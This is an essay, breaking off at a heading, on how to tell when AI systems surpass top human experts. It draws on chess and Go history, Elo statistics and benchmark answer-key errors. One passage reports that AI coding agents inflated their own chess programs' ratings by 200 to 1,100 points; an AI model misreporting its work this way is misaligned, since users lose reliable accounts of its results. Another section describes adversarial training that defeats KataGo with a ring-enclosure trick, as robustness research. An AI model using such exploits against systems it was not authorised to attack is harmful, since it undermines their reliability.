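# How to tell when an AI system has surpassed the best human experts in a technical field

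## What does it mean to surpass the best experts?

An AI system has surpassed the best human experts in a technical field when it can do things in that field that none of them can do. Chess programs reached that point decades ago. Research mathematics seemed out of reach until 2026, when AI systems started to answer questions that specialists had failed to answer for generations. In *Le Jour où… « L’IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* ("The day AI did maths better than I could"), the French mathematician Gabriel Peyré (2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, among the year's results. He accepts that AI now finds proofs he would not have found.

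In the same piece, though, Peyré writes that it makes little sense to ask whether people or machines are better at mathematics. He may well be right about mathematics as a whole, but the question makes sense for a specific task under stated conditions, and it often has an answer. Much of the confusion comes from not specifying the task and conditions.

The *expert frontier* is the most that the best human experts in a field can do at a given date, with a stated amount of time, tools and help. A system is *superhuman* on a task when it exceeds the expert frontier on that task under named conditions. Beating an average person or an average professional does not count.

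This standard is stricter than the one many AI researchers use. They compare systems with a *human baseline*, the score that a specified group of people, not necessarily experts, gets on the same test under specified conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That is reasonable for studying artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most tasks. But it can't show whether a system has surpassed experts, since a system could beat everyone in the sample at algebraic geometry and still know less of it than a beginning graduate student. Even educated baselines can mislead. On MATH, a test built from high-school competition problems, an average computer science PhD student scored around 40%, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based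 AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. By 2024 OpenAI's model o1 scored 94.8%, but nobody concluded that it was better at mathematics than mathematicians.

### Some basic notions

A *proof* is a chain of reasoning, without gaps, that leads from statements mathematicians already accept to a new statement, which is then called a *theorem*. A *conjecture* is an unproved statement that somebody has put forward as probably true. An *open problem* is a question that specialists have posed and nobody has answered. This includes whether any unresolved conjecture is true, as well as questions on which nobody has a good guess. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind a famous collection of problems. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum put the total at 1,217, of which 692 were still open at the time.

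Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it. A *proof assistant* is software that checks every step, once somebody has written the theorem and its proof in a formal language that resembles computer code. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) uses it with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified.

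A *language model* is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore write an essay, a computer program or a proof on request. In practice, people use the model through a *harness*, which is software that splits up the work, runs tools, checks drafts and calls the model many times.

The harness can decide the result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) gives scores for one small model on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. After training, the model scored 291 points. With a harness that generated, evaluated and refined many candidate solutions, it scored 468. The gold-medal threshold was 438.3, so the model reached gold only with that harness. Comparisons with people always involve a model plus a harness,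 so a claim about "the model" is incomplete if it omits the harness.

### Compared with whom?

The simplest comparison is with the best individual. A larger system from the same IOI research team competed in the 2026 contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the top human scored 498.27. This is about as clean as a contest comparison gets. But the top human was a teenager, and professional programmers cannot enter, so surpassing the best contestant is not quite the same as surpassing the best experts in programming.

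Teams are harder to beat than individuals. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fixed the technology at a past date because better tools let people do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. At the extreme, people could build a superintelligence and hand it the task, and then nothing would ever count as beyond them. Nobody can run the comparison, because it would take well over a hundred thousand person-years of expert work on one problem. The closest real-life equivalent is a famous open problem on which a whole profession has already spent decades.

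It seems wrong to take computers away from experts who use them every day. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that self-driving cars should be compared with drivers who have assistance technology, since real drivers have it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, uses a workable compromise. Its human experts got the same computing budget, hours and AI programmer as the systems under test, but had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the baseline. The best of two or three good researchers is probably some way short of the best in the field, so beating this baseline is a strong result but doesn't prove that a system is superhuman.

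If the experts may use the system they are competing against, it can never beat them, because they can always submit its answer. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, under which a system counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI) when it does as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They note that this could be a much higher bar, and they keep their first definition.

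### On what terms?

Changing the time limit can reverse the result of a comparison between people and an AI system. *PaperBench* (2025) had people and o1 try to replicate published AI research. The model was ahead early on, while the people were perhaps still digesting the paper, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The people overtook it after 24 hours and were still ahead at 36 hours. o1 is long out of date, but this reversal is a good reason to distrust any comparison with a single time limit.

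Some definitions include a time limit. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* defines a "vastly superhuman" system as one that can produce a formal proof or disproof in a couple of hours wherever a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. Such a system would count as superhuman because of its speed, even if it never proved anything that people could not eventually have proved.

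The same is true of cost. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Employing a research mathematician for a few days costs as much.

The same release shows how much a system's best performance can differ from what it does reliably. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of what it tried, and Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372. Whether the hundreds of successes matter more than the roughly 90% failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. In mathematics, a wrong proof does little harm if somebody catches it, and one correct proof settles the question for good, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in bridge design.

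A system could surpass the best experts at one task without surpassing them in the whole field. Proving theorems is a large part of mathematics, for example, but a system could do it better than any living person and still be mediocre at deciding what to prove. Peyré found only one result among OpenAI's manuscripts that related to his own research in applied mathematics. Part of that research concerns how cells develop, where the difficulty is often to find a mathematical question whose answer would teach us something about the cells. He does this by talking to biologists, and he would find it very hard to hand that stage over to AI.

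### Three published definitions

*The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports the ideas of Sanjeev Arora, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton who gave a talk on the subject in September 2025. Arora defines a superhuman AI mathematician as one that proves more theorems than humans have. This compares the system with the whole profession over its whole history, but a simple count is a rather low bar, because a computer can prove any number of worthless statements about arithmetic. The definition needs some criterion for which theorems are worth proving. It would also exclude a system that proved only ten theorems, even if all of them were beyond any human.

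Morris and colleagues rank systems by percentile instead. They compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent in English. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") at the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than 100% of humans. They rate narrow systems separately from general ones. In 2023 they placed the chess program Stockfish at the top level for narrow systems and Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world champion in 1997, one level below.

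Only the last step on this scale matters here, and it is a large one. If 100,000 people have a skill, a system at the 99th percentile may still have a thousand people ahead of it. The comparison is also with individuals, so a system could reach the top level and still lose to a good team.

The third definition comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Under the rules of its market *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, AI must be able to solve any problem, stated on a single page, that a team of Fields medallists can solve. (The Fields Medal is the best-known prize in mathematics.) It must also beat the best humans on cost and speed. The rules explicitly exclude choosing good questions from the test.

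If a system solves a famous open problem but then fails at problems that amateurs can do, the judge should, under the rules, consider whether a human with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time. One bettor objected that a system might publish 300 papers of counterexamples to conjectures in a top journal, and so look like the greatest ever by some measures, without making mathematicians obsolete. The objection was fair, but it fits the 2026 results poorly, because Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

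A second market, Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, has rules that are closer to measurable. To satisfy them, a publicly available AI system working autonomously must be more likely to solve a typical open conjecture, worth a journal paper if solved, within a year of serious work than professional mathematicians who may collaborate and use computers but not AI. A system can satisfy these rules while failing on most conjectures, as long as the mathematicians fail more often, but it could not satisfy the Fields medallists' rules that way. OpenAI's unreleased model would not qualify here however good it was, though the first market doesn't require a system to be publicly available.

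### A worked example

Suppose ten specialists in ten fields each took about a year to solve one hard problem in their own field. A new system that has never seen their solutions solves all ten problems in a day.

| Opponent | Task and time allowed | Is the system superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist | Own problem, no time limit | No, it is a draw |
| Each specialist | Own problem, one day | Yes |
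| The best single mathematician | All ten problems, a whole career | Very probably |
| The ten specialists as a team | All ten problems, no time limit | No, they have solved them |
| The ten specialists as a team | All ten problems, one day | Yes |
| The same team, with access to the system | All ten problems, one day | No, they can pass on its answers |
| The profession so far | Results nobody had before | No, it has added none |

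So the system is superhuman in speed and very probably in breadth, although it has not solved any problem that was out of human reach. Under the percentile levels, it would rank as superhuman on the set of ten because no individual can match it there. It does not meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set, or Arora's.

The Fields medallists' rules leave the question open because the ten problems chosen were all ones that specialists solved. The example doesn't show whether the system could solve problems on which the specialists failed, or whether it would fail on the many other problems that people have solved.

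### Three ways of finding out

The most direct way to tell whether an AI system has surpassed the best experts is to have both attempt the same task under the same conditions and compare their scores, as in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) or a chess match. This requires a task with a clear score and opponents who really are the best, and both are rare in research.

Mechanical checking requires no opponents. Every proof in Lean must pass a check by a small trusted component called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how people rushed to run the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis through an independent checker as well. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) cautions that AI-written code needs some further tests before anyone relies on it. Mechanical checking can establish that a result is correct, but evidence of whether people could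 have found the result has to come from the history of their attempts.

When there is neither a score nor a formal proof, specialists have to read the work and judge it. Nature reported that in the second round of First Proof, a set of research-level problems, a jury of anonymous specialists marked the answers and gave the best model 6 out of 10. Judges can often recognise a good argument that they would never have found themselves, so this method works somewhat beyond the level of the best experts, though it is much less clear how far beyond.

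## How did games show that machines had passed the best players?

Chess had a clear score and world champions who were willing to play machines, but it still took years of matches to establish that the machines were ahead. The most famous match, in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, established little by itself, mainly because it lasted only six games and Deep Blue won by one point.

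### From a score to a rating

Chess players express strength as an *Elo rating*, a number set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If one player leads the other by D points, the leader's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating lead (D) | Expected score per game (E) |
|---|---|
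| 0 | 0.50 |
| 58 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 700 | 0.98 |

The choice of curve is a convention. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) describes Arpad Elo's original method, which assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve. With that curve, a 75% score corresponds to a lead of 200 points, nearly the same as in the other version. Prost puts an average club player at about 1500, an international master above 2400 and a grandmaster, the highest title, above 2500.

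The formula also works in reverse. If a player takes a fraction s of the points, the implied rating lead is D = −400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1). Almost any match therefore gives a rating difference, but a short match gives a very uncertain one.

### What six games could show

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one. It scored 3.5 points out of 6, or 0.583, which implies an Elo rating lead of 58 points.

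Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, use a standard formula for the uncertainty of such an estimate after N games:

standard error ≈ 400 / (ln 10 × √(N × s × (1 − s)))

For six games and a score of 0.583, the formula gives a standard error of 144 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −224 to +340. But the formula treats every game as a win or a loss, and draws make a score vary less. With the actual mix of results, the standard error falls to about 100 points and the interval narrows to between −138 and +255. Both intervals rest on an approximation that is rough for so few games, but both are compatible with Deep Blue being much stronger than Kasparov and with Kasparov being more than 100 points stronger.

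If Deep Blue and Kasparov were exactly equal, with a win, a draw and a loss equally likely in each game, Deep Blue would still score at least 3.5 points in 40% of six-game matches (294 of the 729 possible sequences of results). To rule out equality by the usual statistical standard, it would have had to keep up the same mix of results for about 68 games.

The conditions made the result even harder to interpret. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, so he was ahead 6.5–5.5 over the twelve games. In 1997 IBM's team could study hundreds of his games, while he had no access to the machine's recent ones, and the rules let the team modify the program between games. He also suspected that a person had intervened during play, but later withdrew the charge, according to Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). IBM then refused a rematch and dismantled the machine, so nobody could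 play the missing 62 games.

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis about a chess program that taught itself, describes Deep Blue and Kasparov as about equally strong, which seems right. Other results from those years were also close. In a 1997 tournament in The Hague, fifty programs beat fifty people by 151.5 points to 148.5. In 1998 a commercial program, Rebel 10, beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3. But six of those eight games were fast, and Anand won the two-game portion at normal tournament speed by 1.5–0.5.

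### The matches that settled it

Three drawn matches followed in 2002 and 2003. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz. Kramnik had months to practise against a copy of the program, a promise that nobody would change it, and the right to adjourn long games overnight and analyse them with that copy. Without these advantages, he might well have done worse.

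Programs then began to win by clear margins. In Bilbao, teams of programs beat teams of strong grandmasters 8.5–3.5 in October 2004 and 8–4 in November 2005. In 2005 Hydra, a dedicated chess computer, beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, 5.5–0.5. Late in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, who was still world champion, 4–2. The table applies the rating formula to each group of results, with intervals that allow for draws.

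| Matches | Games | Machines' points | Implied lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 6 | 3.5 | 58 | −138 to +255 |
| Three matches against Kramnik and Kasparov, 2002–03 | 18 | 9 | 0 | −107 to +107 |
| Two Bilbao events, Hydra–Adams and Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2004–06 | 36 | 26 | 166 | +81 to +251 |

Only the last row rules out equal strength. It pools several programs and several opponents, not all of whom were among the very best. Sergey Karjakin, who scored the only human win at the first event, was 14 and rated 2576 at the time. So the machines' lead over the world champion was probably smaller than 166 points. But they lost only two of the 36 games, which is hard to attribute to luck.

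Some matches are stronger evidence than others. If the players were equal and each result equally likely, a machine would score at least as well as Hydra did in about 1% of matches, and at least as well as Deep Fritz's 4–2 against Kramnik in 23%. Deep Fritz also won one of its two games because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move. If that match had been the only evidence, the case that machines had passed the best players would have looked about as strong as it did in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

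That was the last major match on even terms. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was a year earlier, on 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in Bilbao. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million, so the advantage no longer depended on very powerful hardware. In 2015 Lai wrote that the best human players had no realistic chance against an engine on a smartphone.

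### Two rating pools

Programs went on playing each other after people stopped playing them, which made the gap between programs and people harder to measure. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the chess engine Stockfish 13 a rating of 3547 in July 2021. They compare it with 2882, the highest rating any person has reached, which Magnus Carlsen held in May 2014. With a lead of 665 points, the engine would have an expected score of about 0.98 per game.

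That subtraction is invalid because the two ratings come from different scales. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. If an engine list added 500 points to every engine, its predictions for engine games would stay the same, but Stockfish's apparent lead over Carlsen would jump from 665 to 1,165. Games between two groups of players keep their ratings on a common scale. An 1800 on one list doesn't mean the same as an 1800 on another because, as Acher and Jézéquel point out, the engine lists and the international chess federation's human list cover separate communities, even though they use the same units.

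Acher and Jézéquel's own experiment shows how inaccurate a rating can be when it is poorly calibrated. They had AI coding agents write 34 chess programs in 17 programming languages, testing them along the way. When Acher and Jézéquel ran the programs against a fixed panel of opponents, they found that the agents' own estimates were roughly 200 to 1,100 points too high. The agents had played too few games, at time limits too short for the programs to search properly. The most overrated programs would lose practically every game, even though their reported ratings made them look like credible opponents.

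So a rating such as 3547 can't show how far a machine exceeds people. Games between engines are still good evidence of which program is stronger and how fast programs improve. Thompson and colleagues assembled a history of programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 37.6 Elo points per year. They used games between people and computers up to 2006 and the world computer championship after that, so the later data come from engine games alone. Prost reports another compilation, in which ratings rose from about 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 in 2011, also roughly 37 points a year.

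Most of the gain coincided with faster hardware. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power accompanied a gain of 242 points, and that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Programs used about 38% more computing power each year, which would correspond to about 34 of the 37.6 points gained a year. But programmers' ideas also improved every year over the six decades studied, so the split between hardware and ideas is less certain than these correlational figures suggest.

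The growth rate also gives a rough date for when the machines drew level. If programs gained 37.6 points a year on a roughly stable human elite, the interval for Deep Blue's lead implies a date between 1990 and early 2001. The 2004–06 results imply a date around 2001, with a range from about 1999 to 2003. Neither estimate is strong evidence by itself, because Deep Blue was a one-off machine and the later opponents were a mixed group, but the tied matches of 2002 and 2003 fit the second estimate well. Chess programs in general may have drawn level a few years after the famous date of 1997.

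### Playing without a rook

Once a program wins every game, the results no longer show how large its lead is. The formula returns an infinite lead whether the true margin is 1,000 points or 2,000. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which scores near the top of a test no longer separate strong performers from stronger ones. A contributor to the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) guessed that one current engine might give up a draw to a person if they played many thousands of games, but nobody is going to run that experiment.

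Unevenly matched chess players have long played at *odds*, where the stronger side starts with some of its pieces missing. In 2008 the engine Rybka gave the grandmaster Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, small advantages such as a pawn and the first move. Milov won narrowly. In 2020 another engine, Komodo, gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a knight and lost 5–1. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that in the last game the players locked the pawns together in a way that removed the tactics Komodo depended on, and the game then moved slowly to checkmate.

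Ordinary engines are at a disadvantage in odds games because, as Lai explains, almost all of them choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly. That assumption is sensible in an even game, but a side that is a knight down loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so it needs positions in which a person is likely to go wrong. Several people working independently of the main project behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on a neural network, started from its standard engine and networks and trained special networks for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. It scored 15 points out of 18, the same proportion that Smerdon had scored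 against Komodo four years earlier.

Results are more extreme at *blitz*, where each player has only a few minutes. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on computers in his home, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook.

Longer games are a stricter test of the machine, because people make fewer mistakes when they have time. In November 2025 a group of strong players met in Jerusalem and played Leela at 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins, eight draws and five losses for Leela in those games, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once. By the same calculation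 as for Deep Blue, 22 points out of 31 correspond to a lead of 155 rating points over opponents who averaged 2166, so Leela performed at 2321. Every human who won a game had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

This number means more than Stockfish's 3547 in one respect, because it comes from games against people with ordinary human ratings. It links the human and engine rating pools, but only for a changed game in which the engine starts with less material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from these results that in slow games a player rated about 2400 should break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If that is right, the best players would still beat Leela in a slow match at knight odds.

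Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the most recent challenge, a $300 prize for the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games against international masters and a grandmaster. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and over 400 more games followed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize by 20 points to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 25–32. Competitors could keep trying until they succeeded, so Xiong's score probably overstates his strength against Leela a little.

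Such games show that the machines' margin at blitz is now enormous, but the margin depends heavily on the time limit. At rook odds, Leela's performance against top players at blitz was about 600 points higher than its performance in Jerusalem. A single figure for the gap between machines and people in chess therefore leaves out the effect of the time limit.

### When did a human partner stop helping?

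A person who loses to an engine can still improve its play. Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player consults an engine and then chooses the move. From 2004, *freestyle* tournaments allowed teams and any kind of consultation. Two American amateurs with three computers won a freestyle event in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. People still added something then, though the amateurs perhaps contributed more skill at managing computers than skill at chess.

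A human partner makes a chess engine stronger only by overruling it, and only if the good corrections help more than the bad ones hurt. Good corrections become rare as the engine improves, but some were still possible in 2008. Klein describes an online game from that year in which Rybka was ahead in material against Nakamura, but the position was completely blocked. Rybka finally made a bad move to avoid a draw by repetition, and Nakamura won. A strong human partner would have taken the draw.

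Nobody can say exactly when human help stopped improving the engines' play. A clean test would be a long match between two copies of an engine on identical hardware, with a grandmaster able to veto one copy's moves. Freestyle teams brought their own engines, hardware and preparation, so their results can't isolate what the grandmaster contributed. But it is fairly clear that the programs had passed the best players by 2006 and that people could still find moves worth correcting after that. A system can therefore be superhuman by the definition used here for some years before it meets the stricter standard that Genewein and colleagues considered, under which it does as well alone as with human help.

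### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and programs took much longer to become strong at it. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading professionals, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

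AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in March 2016, but five games are weak evidence. If no games are drawn, a player has a 19% chance of beating an equal opponent by at least 4–1. Better evidence came the following winter, when an improved version, playing under the name Master, won 60 fast online games in a row against top professionals. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than one time in twenty, so the run suggests a lead of at least 500 Elo points over those opponents at that speed. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 at a slower pace. It took about fourteen months to settle whether machines had passed the best players in Go, compared with roughly a decade in chess, largely because Master played enough games.

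### The program that lost to a weak opponent

All of these calculations assume that strength is a single quantity, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more easily. A later experiment in Go contradicted this assumption.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any professional. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the *adversary*, by having it play against KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The adversary was trained only to find whatever beat KataGo, whereas ordinary training aims at good play against all opponents.

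The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that are superhuman in normal play, yet human amateurs can easily beat the adversary. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In its best-known method, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then encloses the ring from the outside. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the group.

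A 97% score implies a lead of about 600 Elo points. Adding that to KataGo's rating would make the adversary by far the highest-rated Go player in history, even though it loses to amateurs. No system that gives each player a single rating can represent results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

Wang and colleagues found that the trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and that expert human players could learn it and consistently win without a computer's help. These findings make the trick more important than if it had worked only for one program against another. Rybka had a similar problem in chess with the blocked position, although Nakamura had no adversary program to help him find it.

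KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. Against the December 2023 version, a retrained adversary still won 65% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 *visits* to possible positions before each move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attack and from another one, which leads KataGo to give away two stones. The researchers then trained another adversary, which used a larger and more elongated ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The repairs made the attack harder, lowering its win rate from 97%, but KataGo still lost more games than it won.

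KataGo's defenders can reply, with good reason, that strength against ordinary opponents and resistance to unusual ones are separate properties, and that only the first was in question. The adversary did not teach anyone to play better Go, and KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally. People also don't usually face an opponent that has practised against a frozen copy of them for millions of games. A human champion might have exploitable habits too, but nobody has been able to check.

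However, the reply fails once the experts know the trick. The rules of Go allow a player to enclose a ring, so the trick counts towards the expert frontier. KataGo was beyond that frontier while its opponents didn't know about the weakness, but the same unrepaired program is not beyond it against experts who have learned the trick. Anyone who claims that a program is superhuman at Go therefore has to specify what its opponents know about it.

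When Kasparov played the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, he had seen none of its recent games. Kramnik received a copy of Deep Fritz more than a month before their 2006 match and still lost. His defeat was less lopsided than many others, but his match was a fairer test in this respect. A contest meant to establish that a system has surpassed the experts should give them the finished system well in advance, along with tools to look for its weaknesses.

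## What can a test with known answers show?

Most technical fields have no world champion for a machine to play, so researchers usually give an AI system a list of questions and mark its answers against an *answer key*, a set of answers that people have written or approved. Such a test is cheap to run and easy to repeat. But somebody already knew every answer in the key, so even a perfect score can't show that a system has done something nobody else could do. Mistakes in the key can also give a better system a lower score.

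### When the key is wrong

FrontierMath is one of the best-known tests of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it from original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The problems come in four tiers, from undergraduate level to research level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI system can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single whole number. An answer that matches the key earns one point, and any other answer earns none. Nobody marks the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct answer backed by a proof.

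In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12. In Tier 4, the research-level tier, 19 of the 50 problems had errors.

Some of these errors may not have affected the answer. But suppose the key had a wrong answer for all 147 problems. A flawless system would have scored 58%. A system able to solve 90% of the problems would have scored about 52%, and one able to solve 60% would have scored about 35%, so the gap between them would have been 17 points instead of 30. Correcting the key would raise every score sharply, even though no system had improved.

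Errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect system's score well below 100%, and nobody knows how far below until someone audits the key. These errors do the most harm when testing systems that may have surpassed the experts, because a system loses the point if it notices a mistake the problem's author made and gets the point if it repeats the mistake. When several strong systems independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, it is worth checking the key before concluding that they are all wrong.

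### Which people, and how long did they have?

A score of 22% on a very hard test could be poor or excellent, depending on what people score. In 2025 Epoch AI held a contest at MIT to compare people's scores on FrontierMath questions with those of OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models on FrontierMath at the time. About forty people took part, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and people with graduate training in the relevant subjects. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

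| | Score on the 23 questions | Adjusted to the difficulty of the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini | 22% | about 37% |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | about 52% |

The model beat the average team by less than one question. It lost to the best team, which scored 26%. At least one team also solved each problem that the model solved.

Whether the model beat the human baseline depends on how that baseline is defined. The average team's score is a rather low standard, because none of the eight teams had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects. Counting a question as solved if any team solved it is too generous to the humans, since they get eight attempts and the model gets one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair baseline for the contest lay between these two, at 20–30%, and suggested 30–50% for the full test, which had a different mix of difficulties.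 But the adjustment for difficulty looks unreliable, because it gives o4-mini 37% on the full test, where the model had scored 19%.

The contest also took place a year before the audit. If its questions had errors at the same rate as the rest of FrontierMath, about ten of the 23 questions given to both the people and the model were faulty. More time would probably have helped the people. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, whereas participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite one. No row in the table measures the expert frontier, because that would require giving teams of specialists days to work.

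In other tests, "human baseline" means something much weaker. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model surpassed the human baseline for efficiency in a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. It used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, but the people tested did not have to be experts in any field.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity group SecureBio presented in 2025, has a much more demanding baseline. It has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 expert virologists. The virologists answered questions in their own specialties, so a low score could not be due to answering outside their field. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, several models did better than most of the experts.

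*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology tests. On the text-only part of the virology test, OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. This is strong evidence that o3 had surpassed typical specialists at answering written questions about laboratory problems, but much weaker evidence about laboratory work itself, where a person has to notice that something looks odd before there is a question to answer.

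### How can a key contain more than any expert knows?

If o3 scored twice as high as the virologists, their score can't have been above 50%. That seems strange for a test written by virologists. Either the key has many errors, as FrontierMath's did, or a group of experts can produce a key that is better than any one member's answers.

A system can outscore every expert on such a test without giving any correct answer that is new to the experts as a group. One reason is that different experts know different things. Suppose ten specialists write ten questions each, and each can answer their own ten plus 30% of the other ninety. Every specialist would score 37 out of 100, although the group could answer every question. A system that scored 70 would beat each specialist by 33 points, even though the group already knew every correct answer it gave.

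The other reason is that individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If three experts answer a yes-or-no question and each independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven experts, it is right 92% of the time. A key made by majority vote could therefore show that a system that was right 85% of the time was more accurate than any expert on the panel. This works much less well when the experts share a misconception, because the majority then confidently agrees on a wrong answer, which goes into the key.

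A test with known answers can show that a system is better than any individual expert, and by how much, up to the limit of what experts collectively know. Beyond that limit, it can't distinguish an extraordinary system from an excellent one. The FrontierMath contest gives a small example of the gap between the best performer and the group. The best team solved six questions, while the eight teams together solved eight.

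### The Olympiad reaches its ceiling

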